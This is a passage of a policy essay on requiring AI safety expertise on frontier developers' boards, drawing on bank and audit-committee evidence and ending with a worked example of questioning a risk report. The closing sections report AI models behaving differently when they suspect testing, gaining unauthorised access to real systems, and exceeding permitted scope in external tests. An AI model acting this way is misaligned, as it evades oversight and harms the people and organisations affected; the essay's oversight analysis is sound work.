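This clause would require every board to disclose each year whether it has an expert. If Anthropic named Dario Amodei as its expert, it would have to disclose that he was not independent. If its committee had only independent members, Anthropic would probably have to report, based on its October 2026 roster, that it had no expert and explain why. OpenAI could name Kolter or Christiano only if the law counted experts on a parent's board. A developer could still comply for years without appointing an expert.

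The bank rule would turn the disclosure into an obligation to appoint someone:

> (1) A developer must maintain a board risk committee with at least one member who has experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of frontier AI models.
>
> (2) The committee's chair must not have worked for the developer in the past three years, or be an immediate relative of anyone who has been an executive officer in that time.
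>
> (3) The committee must meet at least quarterly, receive a report each quarter from the executive responsible for monitoring risk, and record its decisions.

A developer with no qualified member would be breaking the law, even if it explained why. Alphabet and Meta, whose 2025 boards had no directors with a background in AI research or AI safety, would probably have to recruit one. But Anthropic could comply by putting Amodei on the committee under an independent chair. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require the experienced member to be independent too, which the bank rule does not do. They would also need to set a deadline for filling a vacancy, like the NRC's one-year limit on temporary appointments.

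The wording of the experience requirement would matter as much as the requirement itself. If lawmakers copied the older phrase "large, complex firms", OpenAI could meet it by naming Robin Vince, a former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, even if nobody on the committee had tested a model. If they required experience managing risk at a frontier AI developer, most eligible people would be current or former employees of the companies under oversight. The draft covers experience with the risks of frontier models, wherever a person gained it, so government testers and outside evaluators would also qualify.

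## Does requiring expertise improve oversight?

An expertise rule improves oversight only if it brings people onto boards whom companies would not otherwise have chosen, and those people catch problems that other directors would have missed. Researchers have looked for both effects at banks and listed companies. The leading AI developers are too few and too new for this kind of study, so nearly all the evidence comes from finance.

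### Do the rules change who joins boards?

The American rule on audit committees seems to have changed boards quickly, even though it only required companies to disclose whether they had a financial expert. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, identified 832 financial experts on their boards in 2004, up from 146 in 2003, according to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005). The share of boards with at least one expert rose from 21 percent to 91 percent.

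Some of this increase was probably relabelling. Before the rule, companies had little reason to call anyone a financial expert, and after it, many could give the title to an accountant or finance chief already on the board. But nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees in 2004 were also new to the board, so companies also recruited from outside.

After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers tried to raise the competence of German banks' supervisory boards, which oversee management. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) found that competence improved only slightly and that public-sector banks lagged behind. Politicians have a large say in who joins the boards of public-sector banks, and competence requirements don't change that.

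Many large American banks already had a risk committee before the Dodd-Frank Act required one. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that 20 percent of listed banks with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee in 2003, over 45 percent in 2007 and over 90 percent in 2014. Among smaller banks, which the act did not cover, the share reached 54 percent by 2018. So some of the large banks would probably have set up a committee without the law.

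### Financial experts on audit committees

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the disclosure rule took effect. They measured how far each company's share price moved, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement. Prices tended to rise when the new director was an expert in accounting, but not when the director had other financial expertise. The rise was concentrated among companies that were already fairly well governed.

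This result casts some doubt on the SEC's 2003 decision to widen its definition of a financial expert to include investors and analysts, because the market seems to have reacted much less favorably to their appointments. However, share prices reflect what investors expect of a director, and investors may be wrong about what the director will later catch. These companies also chose to appoint an expert, and a company pressured into appointing one might not benefit in the same way. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, a smaller study with the same limits, found that share prices rose after companies appointed financial experts. It covered 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001, mostly by small companies.

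Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are closer to what an audit committee is supposed to prevent. In 2005 Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 US companies that had restated their earnings with 159 similar companies that had not. Companies with a financial expert among their independent directors were less likely to have restated, while the independence of the board made no clear difference. This is some of the best evidence that experts catch errors. But a company that wants an accountant on its board may be more careful with its accounts anyway, and restatements include only the errors that somebody discovered.

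An expert also needs enough standing to be heard. Later research compared audit committee members with their companies' executives on measures such as the number of other public company boards they sat on. Expertise was associated with less earnings manipulation mainly where committee members also had high standing relative to management. A little-known academic overseeing a famous founder could lack that standing despite having the expertise.

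### Bank boards and the crisis of 2008

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Each person could score up to 14 points: three for education, six for experience in finance and five for experience in management. One question was whether the person had ever worked in banking, according to a summary on the economics website VoxEU. Hau and Thum then averaged the scores for each board.

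Banks whose boards scored lower on financial competence lost more in the crisis. According to INSEAD Knowledge, public-sector banks lost about three times as much on average as private banks, and their boards had about a third of the financial competence. But public banks differed from private ones in other ways. Until 2005, for example, many could borrow cheaply because the state guaranteed their debts, and some put the money into foreign securities that later collapsed. With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of an inexperienced board from the effects of public ownership.

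Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, studied Spain's savings banks, or cajas, many of which had lent heavily against property. How a caja appointed its board and what role political parties played on it had little to do with how much it had lent for property. The chair's background mattered more, and cajas whose chairs had banking experience and postgraduate education tended to have healthier loans.

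The Spanish government reformed the cajas' boards in 2010, and a senior official quoted by LSE said this research had contributed to the reform. The sample is small, though, because Spain had only about 45 cajas. The better-run cajas may also have attracted better-qualified chairs. Many chairs had executive powers, so the result may apply more to managers than to part-time directors.

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US bank holding companies with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the financial crisis, but performed much worse during it. In an earlier version of the paper, Minton and colleagues found that this underperformance was greater at larger banks.

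Minton and colleagues found that their results were not due to powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve anything. They think the experts supported risks that looked profitable for shareholders at the time. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a bank that planned to trade complicated securities had good reason to recruit directors who understood them.

In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found the same pattern among 200 German regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspected that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. As in the American study, though, experts were not randomly assigned to banks.

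### When Congress made banks set up risk committees

A law that forces some companies to change can provide a better test, because those companies did not choose the change themselves. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used the Dodd-Frank Act in this way. Of the 52 large banks in their main comparison, 38 already had a risk committee when the act became law and 14 had to create one. They estimated the effect of the requirement as follows:

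Effect = (change in risk at the 14 banks) − (change in risk at the 38 banks)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as calmer markets after the crisis. The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price varied from day to day. Risk fell in both groups, slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A second test compared banks just above and below the act's $10 billion threshold and also found no effect.

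The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and ran 120 variations of the tests, some of which concerned a separate requirement for the largest banks to have a chief risk officer. Their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports no significant effect in 83 percent of the tests. The requirements were associated with significantly higher risk in 14 percent and significantly lower risk in 3 percent, and chance alone could produce about as many results showing lower risk.

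Fourteen banks is a small group, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. During the crisis, risk had risen more at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall there afterwards. This could have hidden a benefit at the other banks, although leaving out 2008 and 2009 did not change the main result.

The study's most serious limit as evidence about expertise is that the researchers could not determine objectively, from directors' published biographies, whether any committee member was an expert in managing risk. They could check whether a committee existed, had an independent chair and met every quarter, so they tested the effect of having a committee, whether or not it included an expert. Shareholders reading the same biographies would have had the same trouble identifying experts.

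Jiang and colleagues studied the same law and reached the opposite conclusion. Using a different statistical method, they found that risk committees reduced banks' risk and improved their loans and profits. Committees with more members, more independent members and more meetings reduced risk further. The main doubt is whether the committees caused these improvements, since Dodd-Frank imposed other rules on large banks at about the same time, including regular stress tests.

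Stulz and colleagues separated banks that set up a committee before 2010 from those that did so later, when the law required it. The later group showed no reduction in risk. In the earlier group, share prices fell less on the worst trading days, although they varied more overall.

In the earlier group, raising the share of experts on a committee from none to half was associated with a fall in non-performing loans, which borrowers have stopped repaying, equal to 0.25 percent of the bank's assets. That is a large fall, since the average in 2006 was about 0.5 percent. Banks with more experts also earned more for the risk they took. But a bank that chooses to put experts on a risk committee probably cares about risk already, and that attitude may explain the results. On committees formed from 2010 onwards, more expertise was associated with larger loan losses and higher profits.

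Neither risk committees nor the experts on them seem to have protected banks during the financial crisis. Of the 61 large banks in the sample, 24 had a risk committee in 2006. Stulz and colleagues found no sign that these banks took less risk or performed better than the others in 2007 and 2008.

In 2017, the same researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. The chairs described active work, including frequent direct contact with the chief risk officer, but said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time. They rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That could mean that management's policies were good or that directors seldom pushed back. The chairs were also hardly neutral judges of their own committees.

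### Silicon Valley Bank

In November 2019, a little over three years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) wrote to the directors that the bank's parent company complied with the specific requirements of the risk committee rule. It also said the chief risk officer had experience managing risk at large, complex financial institutions. The letter was made public after the failure.

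The company then tripled in size in two years. In May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's banking regulator wrote again, this time criticizing the board for "lacking members with relevant large financial institution risk management experience". The risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other executives present, and it relied heavily on the chief executive's opinion of her work. By then, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the supervisors and the bank had both concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of this size. She left in April 2022, and the bank did not replace her until December.

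The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. It had exceeded its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 management responded by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the state regulator closed the bank the next day.

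A director who had managed risk at a large bank would probably have asked why the same limit kept being broken and who had approved the new assumption. This was ordinary banking risk, and understanding it did not take rare knowledge. But the board had other weaknesses that expertise might not have fixed. The Federal Reserve found that management did not properly highlight the bank's shortage of ready cash to the board until November 2022, and that executives' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and share returns. It also found that the directors put short-term profit ahead of managing risk, and one director told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

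The supervisors had plenty of expertise, and they were slow too. They rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, partly because profits were good, even though they repeatedly noted weaknesses. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The Federal Reserve (2023) was judging its own staff, prepared its review in less than seven weeks, and acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. But the supervisors had criticised the board's lack of experience nine months before the failure, so that criticism does not depend on hindsight. The case suggests that a company can outgrow its directors' expertise within a few years. An AI developer could do so faster, and a check made only when a director joins the board would miss the problem.

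### Why the results conflict

Researchers have used the word "expertise" for quite different things and have looked for its effects in different places.

| Study | What counted as expertise | What the researchers measured | Where there was more expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFond and colleagues | Accounting experience, separately from other financial expertise | Share prices after appointments | Prices rose, for accounting experts only |
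| Hau and Thum | Points for education, finance and management experience | Losses in the crisis | Smaller losses |
| Minton and colleagues | Financial expertise among independent directors | Risk before the crisis and performance during it | More risk, worse performance |
| Froneberg and colleagues | Financial expertise on the supervisory board | Risk and performance, 2004 to 2009 | More risk, no better performance |
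| Stulz and colleagues, committees formed before 2010 | Outside experience on a risk committee or as finance chief or treasurer, or a degree in business or finance | Bad loans and returns for the risk taken | Fewer bad loans, better returns |

In the last of these studies, a director with an MBA but no experience of managing risk would count as an expert. Studies that define expertise so differently are unlikely to all produce the same result.

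The experts' loyalties probably matter more. A bank's shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while deposit insurance and sometimes taxpayers bear part of the loss when it fails. An expert who serves the shareholders well may therefore help the bank take more risk. Audit committees rarely face this conflict, because most shareholders want accurate accounts, so a director who finds an error is usually helping them.

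Companies also choose their experts to suit their goals: a cautious bank may recruit a risk manager, and an ambitious one may recruit a trader. A study that simply compares banks will therefore find a correlation between expertise and the goals banks already had. When the law removed some of that choice, most of the benefit of expertise disappeared, although Jiang and colleagues disagree.

The effect of adding an expert may also depend on how much expertise the board already has. Many directors of German public banks had no background in finance, so adding one banker to such a board could prevent elementary mistakes. Adding another to an American board that already had several might increase its confidence more than it improved its judgment. This would reconcile the German and Spanish results with the American ones, but it fits the results for German cooperative banks less well.

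Finally, accounting errors are common. Hundreds of companies restate their accounts over a few years, so researchers can compare companies with expert directors to those without. A banking crisis happens once in a generation and hits most banks at the same time, so the studies of 2008 are all, in a sense, studies of one event. In quiet years researchers have to use substitutes such as share price movements, and a reckless bank can look safe on these measures for a long time.

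### How far this applies to AI developers

Research on directors who understand technology mostly concerns profit. In 2025 MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported that companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI had a return on equity about 11 percentage points above their industry's average. Successful companies can recruit such directors more easily, so the directors may not have caused the higher returns. The finding is also weak evidence about safety, since a developer might raise its profits by releasing a model before testing it properly. If the SEC had adopted its proposal on cybersecurity expertise, researchers could have compared the number of successful cyberattacks before and after the rule took effect.

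The audit committee studies modestly support defining expertise narrowly. By analogy, a director who has tested frontier models might improve oversight more than one who has run a software company. But the analogy is loose, because AI safety has no shared standards comparable to accounting rules.

Expert directors could also help a developer take larger risks, because shareholders can gain from an early release while the public would bear much of any harm. Expert directors may have helped American banks take larger risks before 2008.

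## How could an expertise rule produce credentials or capture instead of scrutiny?

Many banks that did badly in 2008 had real experts on their boards. An expertise rule can also fail because the people it brings in are experts only in name, or because their colleagues stop asking questions once an expert arrives. Even capable experts may depend on the industry they oversee, or all come from the same small circle.

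### New titles for the same directors

Credentialism means treating a certificate or job title as proof of ability that it does not measure. The rule on audit committee financial experts gave companies an opportunity to do this. Ford, Alcoa and dozens of other companies pressed the SEC to widen its definition of a financial expert. As the SEC prepared to do so, Commissioner Cynthia Glassman said in the Los Angeles Times' *SEC to Redefine ‘Financial Expert’* that the commissioners wanted to include "luminaries like Warren Buffett".

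About two years after the rule took effect, CFO, a magazine for finance chiefs, looked up the experts whom Fortune 500 companies had named. Of the roughly 850 people, more than half were current or former chief executives, about 16 percent had been finance chiefs, and 8 percent had been public auditors. Costco asked the chairman of its audit committee, Charles Munger, to accept the title. Citigroup named Judith Rodin, a psychologist and former university president, without mentioning any financial experience, and told the magazine it had no further information.

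Claims of cybersecurity expertise spread similarly, although no rule required them. In *Specialist Directors*, Shapira and Nili (2024) examined 149 companies that published a table of their directors' skills with a line for cybersecurity. In 2022, 723 directors claimed the skill, and 570 of those claims were new since 2019. Shapira and Nili attributed 371 of the new claims to changes in reporting, mostly companies adding the line to their tables, and 199 to new directors. They found language describing a cyber expert in 275 of the 723 biographies, though the other directors may still have known something about the subject. One director who helps choose board members told them that under outside pressure "everybody's checking every box".

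Still, 199 new directors is a real change, and companies also recruited many outsiders after the financial expert rule. The title may also affect how existing directors behave. Costco's finance chief, who was not a neutral source, told CFO magazine that Munger and his colleagues had begun pressing management about where the company could be surprised.

Lawmakers could make relabelling harder by testing what candidates can do. An examiner might give each candidate an old safety report with known flaws and ask what else the candidate would want to know before approving the model. This would be expensive because examiners would need new reports as old ones leaked. Eminent candidates might also refuse to take part. J. Michael Cook, who chaired the audit committees of two large companies, told CFO magazine he saw no need "to give everyone a 20-question exam". A cheaper option is to make the developer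 publish how its expert meets each part of the definition. Lawyers would soon produce standard wording, but a claim as weak as Citigroup's would be easier to spot.

### Leaving the questions to the expert

Suppose a developer appoints a researcher who really understands frontier models. The other directors find the test reports difficult, so they wait to hear what she thinks. Disagreeing with her would take days of study, and they spend that time on the company's finances instead. After a few meetings they treat her silence as approval, so management only has to convince her.

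Shapira and Nili call this authority bias. Directors and recruiters they interviewed raised it unprompted, usually about cybersecurity experts. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026) give a similar warning about AI experts and add that having one may give the other directors less reason to learn about AI. The three, who are lawyers advising companies, still think a company should appoint a good AI expert if it finds one.

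The usual example is Enron, which collapsed in 2001. The head of its audit committee was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school, according to strategy+business. One management professor suggested that other directors had deferred to their financially sophisticated colleagues. But *Characteristics of a Rubber Stamp Board* (2024), which drew on Enron's corporate records from 1997 to 2001, found that the directors routinely challenged management and approved its proposals anyway. So deference to experts can explain only part of what went wrong.

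Boards without an expert also defer to others. In the *Southern Peru* case of 2011, a Delaware court found that directors of a mining company had relied on "inscrutable" analyses by their bankers at Goldman Sachs when they bought another company from their controlling shareholder. If directors defer to somebody, an independent colleague seems safer than an executive who wants to release the model. Shapira and Nili doubt this argument, because directors may trust a colleague more than an executive and so question the colleague even less. Their objection is weaker at an AI developer, where executives have much to gain from a favourable reading of the test results.

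Appointing a second expert would help, because the other directors would hear the experts' disagreements and have to think about them. CFO magazine found that 222 of the Fortune 500 companies had named more than one financial expert, and a recruiter told the magazine that committee chairs generally preferred this because it encouraged debate. But a second expert would take up another seat on a small board and have to come from a very small pool. A board could also have its non-experts ask their questions first, which would only take time.

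It also matters whether the expert chairs the committee. *The Accounting Financial Expertise of the Audit Committee Chair and Oversight Effectiveness*, a study summary from the American Accounting Association, suggests that a committee gets the full benefit of accounting expertise only if the chair has it. A chair can put a subject on the agenda and keep it there. But colleagues may find it even harder to contradict an expert who also runs the meeting.

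Some experts instead hold back. A Carleton University researcher interviewed directors of Canadian public companies and found that some did not think of themselves as experts, despite the credentials on their CVs, and that boards did not always use the expertise they had.

### Experts who depend on the industry

Capture happens when overseers come to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those they oversee. Most research on it concerns government regulators, but company directors are at least as vulnerable to it, because the company they oversee also pays them.

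Material capture works through money and careers. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because a rule matters far more to the companies than to any one voter. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported that US patent examiners had granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. However, future employers may also look for evidence of skill. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had mostly pursued their cases more aggressively.

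An AI safety researcher might own shares in a former employer, hope for a job at a developer, or need its unreleased models for research. Gesser and colleagues also mention investments in AI companies and commercial ties to suppliers. A developer can ask candidates to declare their shares and contracts, but it can't easily get them to declare that they hope for a future job.

Capture can also be intellectual, which requires no payment. The law professor James Kwak, writing about the financial crisis, argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people they know socially. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from the inside at its president's request. According to ProPublica, which published his findings in 2014, he found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks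 and were afraid to speak up. He recommended hiring people who would think differently, even if they were disruptive.

Carmen Segarra, one of the specialists the New York Fed hired afterwards, worked there for seven months. She said it fired her for refusing to change a critical finding about Goldman Sachs, while the New York Fed said it fired her for her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

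People who gained their expertise at an AI developer may share assumptions that they no longer notice. They might assume that a model is fit for release once it passes the tests its developer designed, or that a delay would only help a less careful rival. A director's job is to question such assumptions, even though both could be true in a given case.

Directors without expertise can be captured too. The Japanese parliament's commission on Fukushima concluded that power companies had captured the nuclear regulators, partly because the companies knew so much more. And some of the AI developers' harshest critics used to work for them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth so he could criticise the company freely.

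Shapira and Nili assumed that demand for experts would not make boards less independent, because enough people with the relevant skills have no ties to a given company's management. That assumption is reasonable for cybersecurity, which people can learn at thousands of companies, but much less so for frontier models, because much of the knowledge comes from working inside a few developers.

A cooling-off period would deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. If lawmakers borrowed the three-year limit that applies to the chairs of bank risk committees, a developer could not appoint anyone who had worked for it since late 2023. The remaining candidates would have little inside experience of the agents the company now sells. Lawmakers could also bar directors from working for any frontier developer for two years after they step down. Many researchers would then decline to serve unless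 the developer paid them well, and that pay would create a new form of dependence. California voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so this ban would probably need a statute.

Long, staggered terms without reappointment would remove a director's reason to please whoever decides on renewals. In Delaware, shareholders can normally remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, so even a controlling founder would have to wait to replace them. But the same rule would protect a director who had stopped keeping up with the field, and a six-year term is long when companies replace their leading models within months.

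Neither remedy does much to reduce intellectual capture, because people keep their assumptions when they change jobs. A board would need experts who trained in different places.

### One movement or one social network

A credential can narrow the field to people who already agree with each other. Critics of AI safety make this charge about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members came to see advanced AI as a leading danger. Fan and Nguyen write that the movement's influence may worsen conflicts of interest at AI startups. They note that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Open Philanthropy's founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Two of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also had ties to the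 movement.

The charge of capture concerns ideas as well as money and friendship. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that effective altruism's donors had built a field around speculative catastrophes while neglecting the harm AI systems were already doing. If lawmakers defined expertise by publications and jobs in that field, its funders would help decide who could sit on boards.

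People who defend the field reply that concern about AI catastrophe extends well beyond effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, were prominent long before the movement existed, and both have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Governments now employ their own testers. Bengio also led an international report on AI safety, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries, that described experts' disagreements at length. The movement's donors paid for much of the early research because few others would, which does not make the results wrong. Its members also disagree about whether Anthropic, where some of them work, should exist.

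The defenders have the better case on the events at OpenAI. The other two directors who voted to dismiss Altman had no prominent role in the movement, and the board said it removed him because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The worry about appointments is harder to rebut. The first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, included the head of an effective altruist organisation's US arm and Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's nonprofit board. By October 2026 the trustees' backgrounds were more varied, but none of them had made a career in AI safety.

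Fan and Nguyen themselves suggest having venture capitalists' trade association list willing researchers. This would rely on a different network, a "tight-knit community" in which, they write, everyone knows of everyone else. Familiarity makes recruiting easier, but it also makes opposing a friend's company awkward.

Having too many experts from the same field can weaken a board, even when the experts are good. *When experts become liabilities*, by Almandoz and Tilcsik, argued that boards with a high proportion of industry insiders make worse decisions when the future is hard to predict, for instance when a bank is growing fast. The study covered more than 1,300 US community banks over 17 years and found that banks with boards dominated by bankers were more likely to fail, according to IESE Business School (2016), where Almandoz taught. Struggling banks may also have recruited more bankers,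 so the boards did not necessarily cause the failures. IESE still recommends having a couple of bankers on a bank's board.

Adding a second expert to the board may not improve scrutiny. Two researchers who trained in the same laboratory might only reassure each other, and the rest of the board would defer to both. A rule could require the two experts to come from different fields, such as model testing and computer security, but each would then be less able to check the other's work.

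Publishing dissent would let outsiders see whether a committee's experts ever disagree. The Bank of England already reports how each member of its interest rate committee votes. A developer's safety committee could do the same for major releases and add a short explanation from anyone who objected. But publicity can discourage argument. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that Federal Reserve officials voiced less disagreement in meetings after learning that transcripts would become public. Directors of a listed company would also have reason to keep quiet because shareholders' lawyers would quote any dissent if a release went wrong.

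### What happens without an expert

*Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, gives some idea of how directors without much expertise supervise a technical risk. The researchers interviewed 38 people, including directors with and without expertise and the specialists who brief them. Directors with little expertise followed the recommendations of regulators and other companies, such as setting aside time to hear from security executives and question them, but their oversight often lacked substance and independence. Even well-meaning directors often put form over substance, according to the summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*. However, the specialists interviewed have an interest in believing that expertise matters, and interviews cannot show whether companies with experts on their boards suffered fewer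 attacks.

At an AI developer, a board like this would hear only management's interpretation of the evidence. It would already defer to, and be intellectually captured by, the people it was supposed to oversee. Adding an expert with some ties to the industry would usually improve it.

An expertise rule could still do harm if it led others to scrutinize the company less. Shapira and Nili warn of "board washing", in which a company advertises its directors' expertise to look more responsible than it is, which eases pressure for direct regulation. Appointing a safety expert in name only would not improve the board's understanding of safety, and it might persuade lawmakers that outside audits were unnecessary.

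Shapira and Nili are sceptical of making every company appoint specialist directors, but they see more sense in it where the subject is central to the business. Their example is Boeing. After two crashes of its 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors. The company settled in 2021 for $237 million and agreed to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 Max in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The US aviation regulator then capped production of the plane and sent more inspectors to the factory.

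## What would count as AI safety competence, and can it be certified?

AI safety competence has no settled meaning yet, whereas both sides had a fair idea of what aircraft safety expertise meant when Boeing agreed to appoint a director who had it. A workable definition of AI safety competence is the knowledge and judgment a director needs to question a developer's claims that its models are safe to train, use or release. It has at least six parts, and a director needs less expertise in each than the specialist who does the work.

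| Part | What a specialist does | What a director must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and alignment tests | Designs tests and tries to draw out everything the model can do | Ask how hard the testers tried and what a good result rules out |
| Risk assessment | Works out how a model could cause serious harm, and how likely that is | Find the assumption that the conclusion depends on and ask what would disprove it |
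| Security of model weights | Builds defences and attacks them | Ask who can copy the weights and which attackers could still steal them |
| Behaviour under test | Looks for signs that a model suspects a test | Ask whether the model would behave the same way without that suspicion |
| Incidents and crises | Traces what happened and contains it | Know who can withdraw a model or stop a training run, and when the board must hear of it |
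| Law | Advises on particular duties | Know what the company has promised in public and what it must report |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copied them could run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards, so a theft can undo most of the company's other precautions.

Risk assessment is where a company's own documents help directors least. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By its standard, a developer should define the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. The developer should then choose measurable warning signs and decide in advance how strong its safeguards must be when each sign appears. The median score was 18 percent,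 and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk. A director could study one of these frameworks closely and still not know how much risk the company considers too much. The grades cover written commitments, though, and a company may do more than it has committed to in writing.

The wording of a developer's framework also matters legally. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is unclear. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, so directors need to know which sentences bind the company.

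### Doing the research and questioning it

A good researcher can be a poor questioner, particularly of work that resembles their own. It is harder to establish that a good questioner can be a poor researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example of skilled questioning. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR had non-public material, which a director could also request.

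In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also of METR, wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report, much like a non-executive director relying on board papers. But all these reviewers evaluate AI professionally, so their reviews don't prove that someone who had never run a test could do as well.

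One person is unlikely to be strong in all six parts. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit of how reliably an AI system copes with errors and attacks may need people trained in machine learning, software, security, statistics and law. If one of these skills is missing, the auditors should explain how that limits their conclusions. A board could do the same and record in its minutes which questions nobody present could judge.

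### A worked example

The following extract is invented. Its claims resemble those in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) and the system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic publishes with new models.

> We assess the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Model X as low. In 1,500 automated audit conversations, we found no sustained attempt to deceive users or avoid monitoring. In 41 percent of these conversations, the model's suspicion that it was being tested influenced its behaviour, but this does not change our overall view. On biological weapons, Model X could help a person with basic training make a known agent, but it could not replace the rare experts who might design a new one. Filters block dangerous requests. We searched our test records and found no unauthorised access to outside systems. An external evaluator reached findings consistent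 with ours.

A competent director might start with the 41 percent of conversations in which the model suspected a test and ask how it would have behaved without that suspicion. If staff answer that it behaved well in all of them, the director should worry, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same result. A better answer would describe tests in which staff suppressed the model's internal signs of suspicion and measured how its behavior changed.

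The real figures are similar. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that Anthropic found this kind of influence in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complained that the system card gave little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The main disagreement in METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage was also that test awareness might have weakened the alignment results.

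A director could also ask what result would have led to a rating higher than "low". If management replies that it weighed all the evidence together, almost any result might have fitted the conclusion. Anthropic did raise its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A director might then ask why the alignment tests had not raised the same doubt earlier.

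On biology, the director should ask who tried to make the model succeed, and for how long. "It scored below our threshold on the standard tests" is a worrying answer if nobody with laboratory experience tried to get more out of the model. Standard tests can also saturate, meaning that they no longer distinguish between strong models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

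The next question is when someone last checked that the filters were running, and on which traffic. "They are on by default" is not enough. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on the risk after disclosing it. A director from an airline or a drug company could have asked this question without knowing any machine learning.

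The director should also ask which records staff searched for incidents, and what the search could have missed. If staff say they checked "everything relevant", the director should ask how they decided what was relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of the company's models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, and staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

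The search should also include tests by outsiders. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute and affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access.

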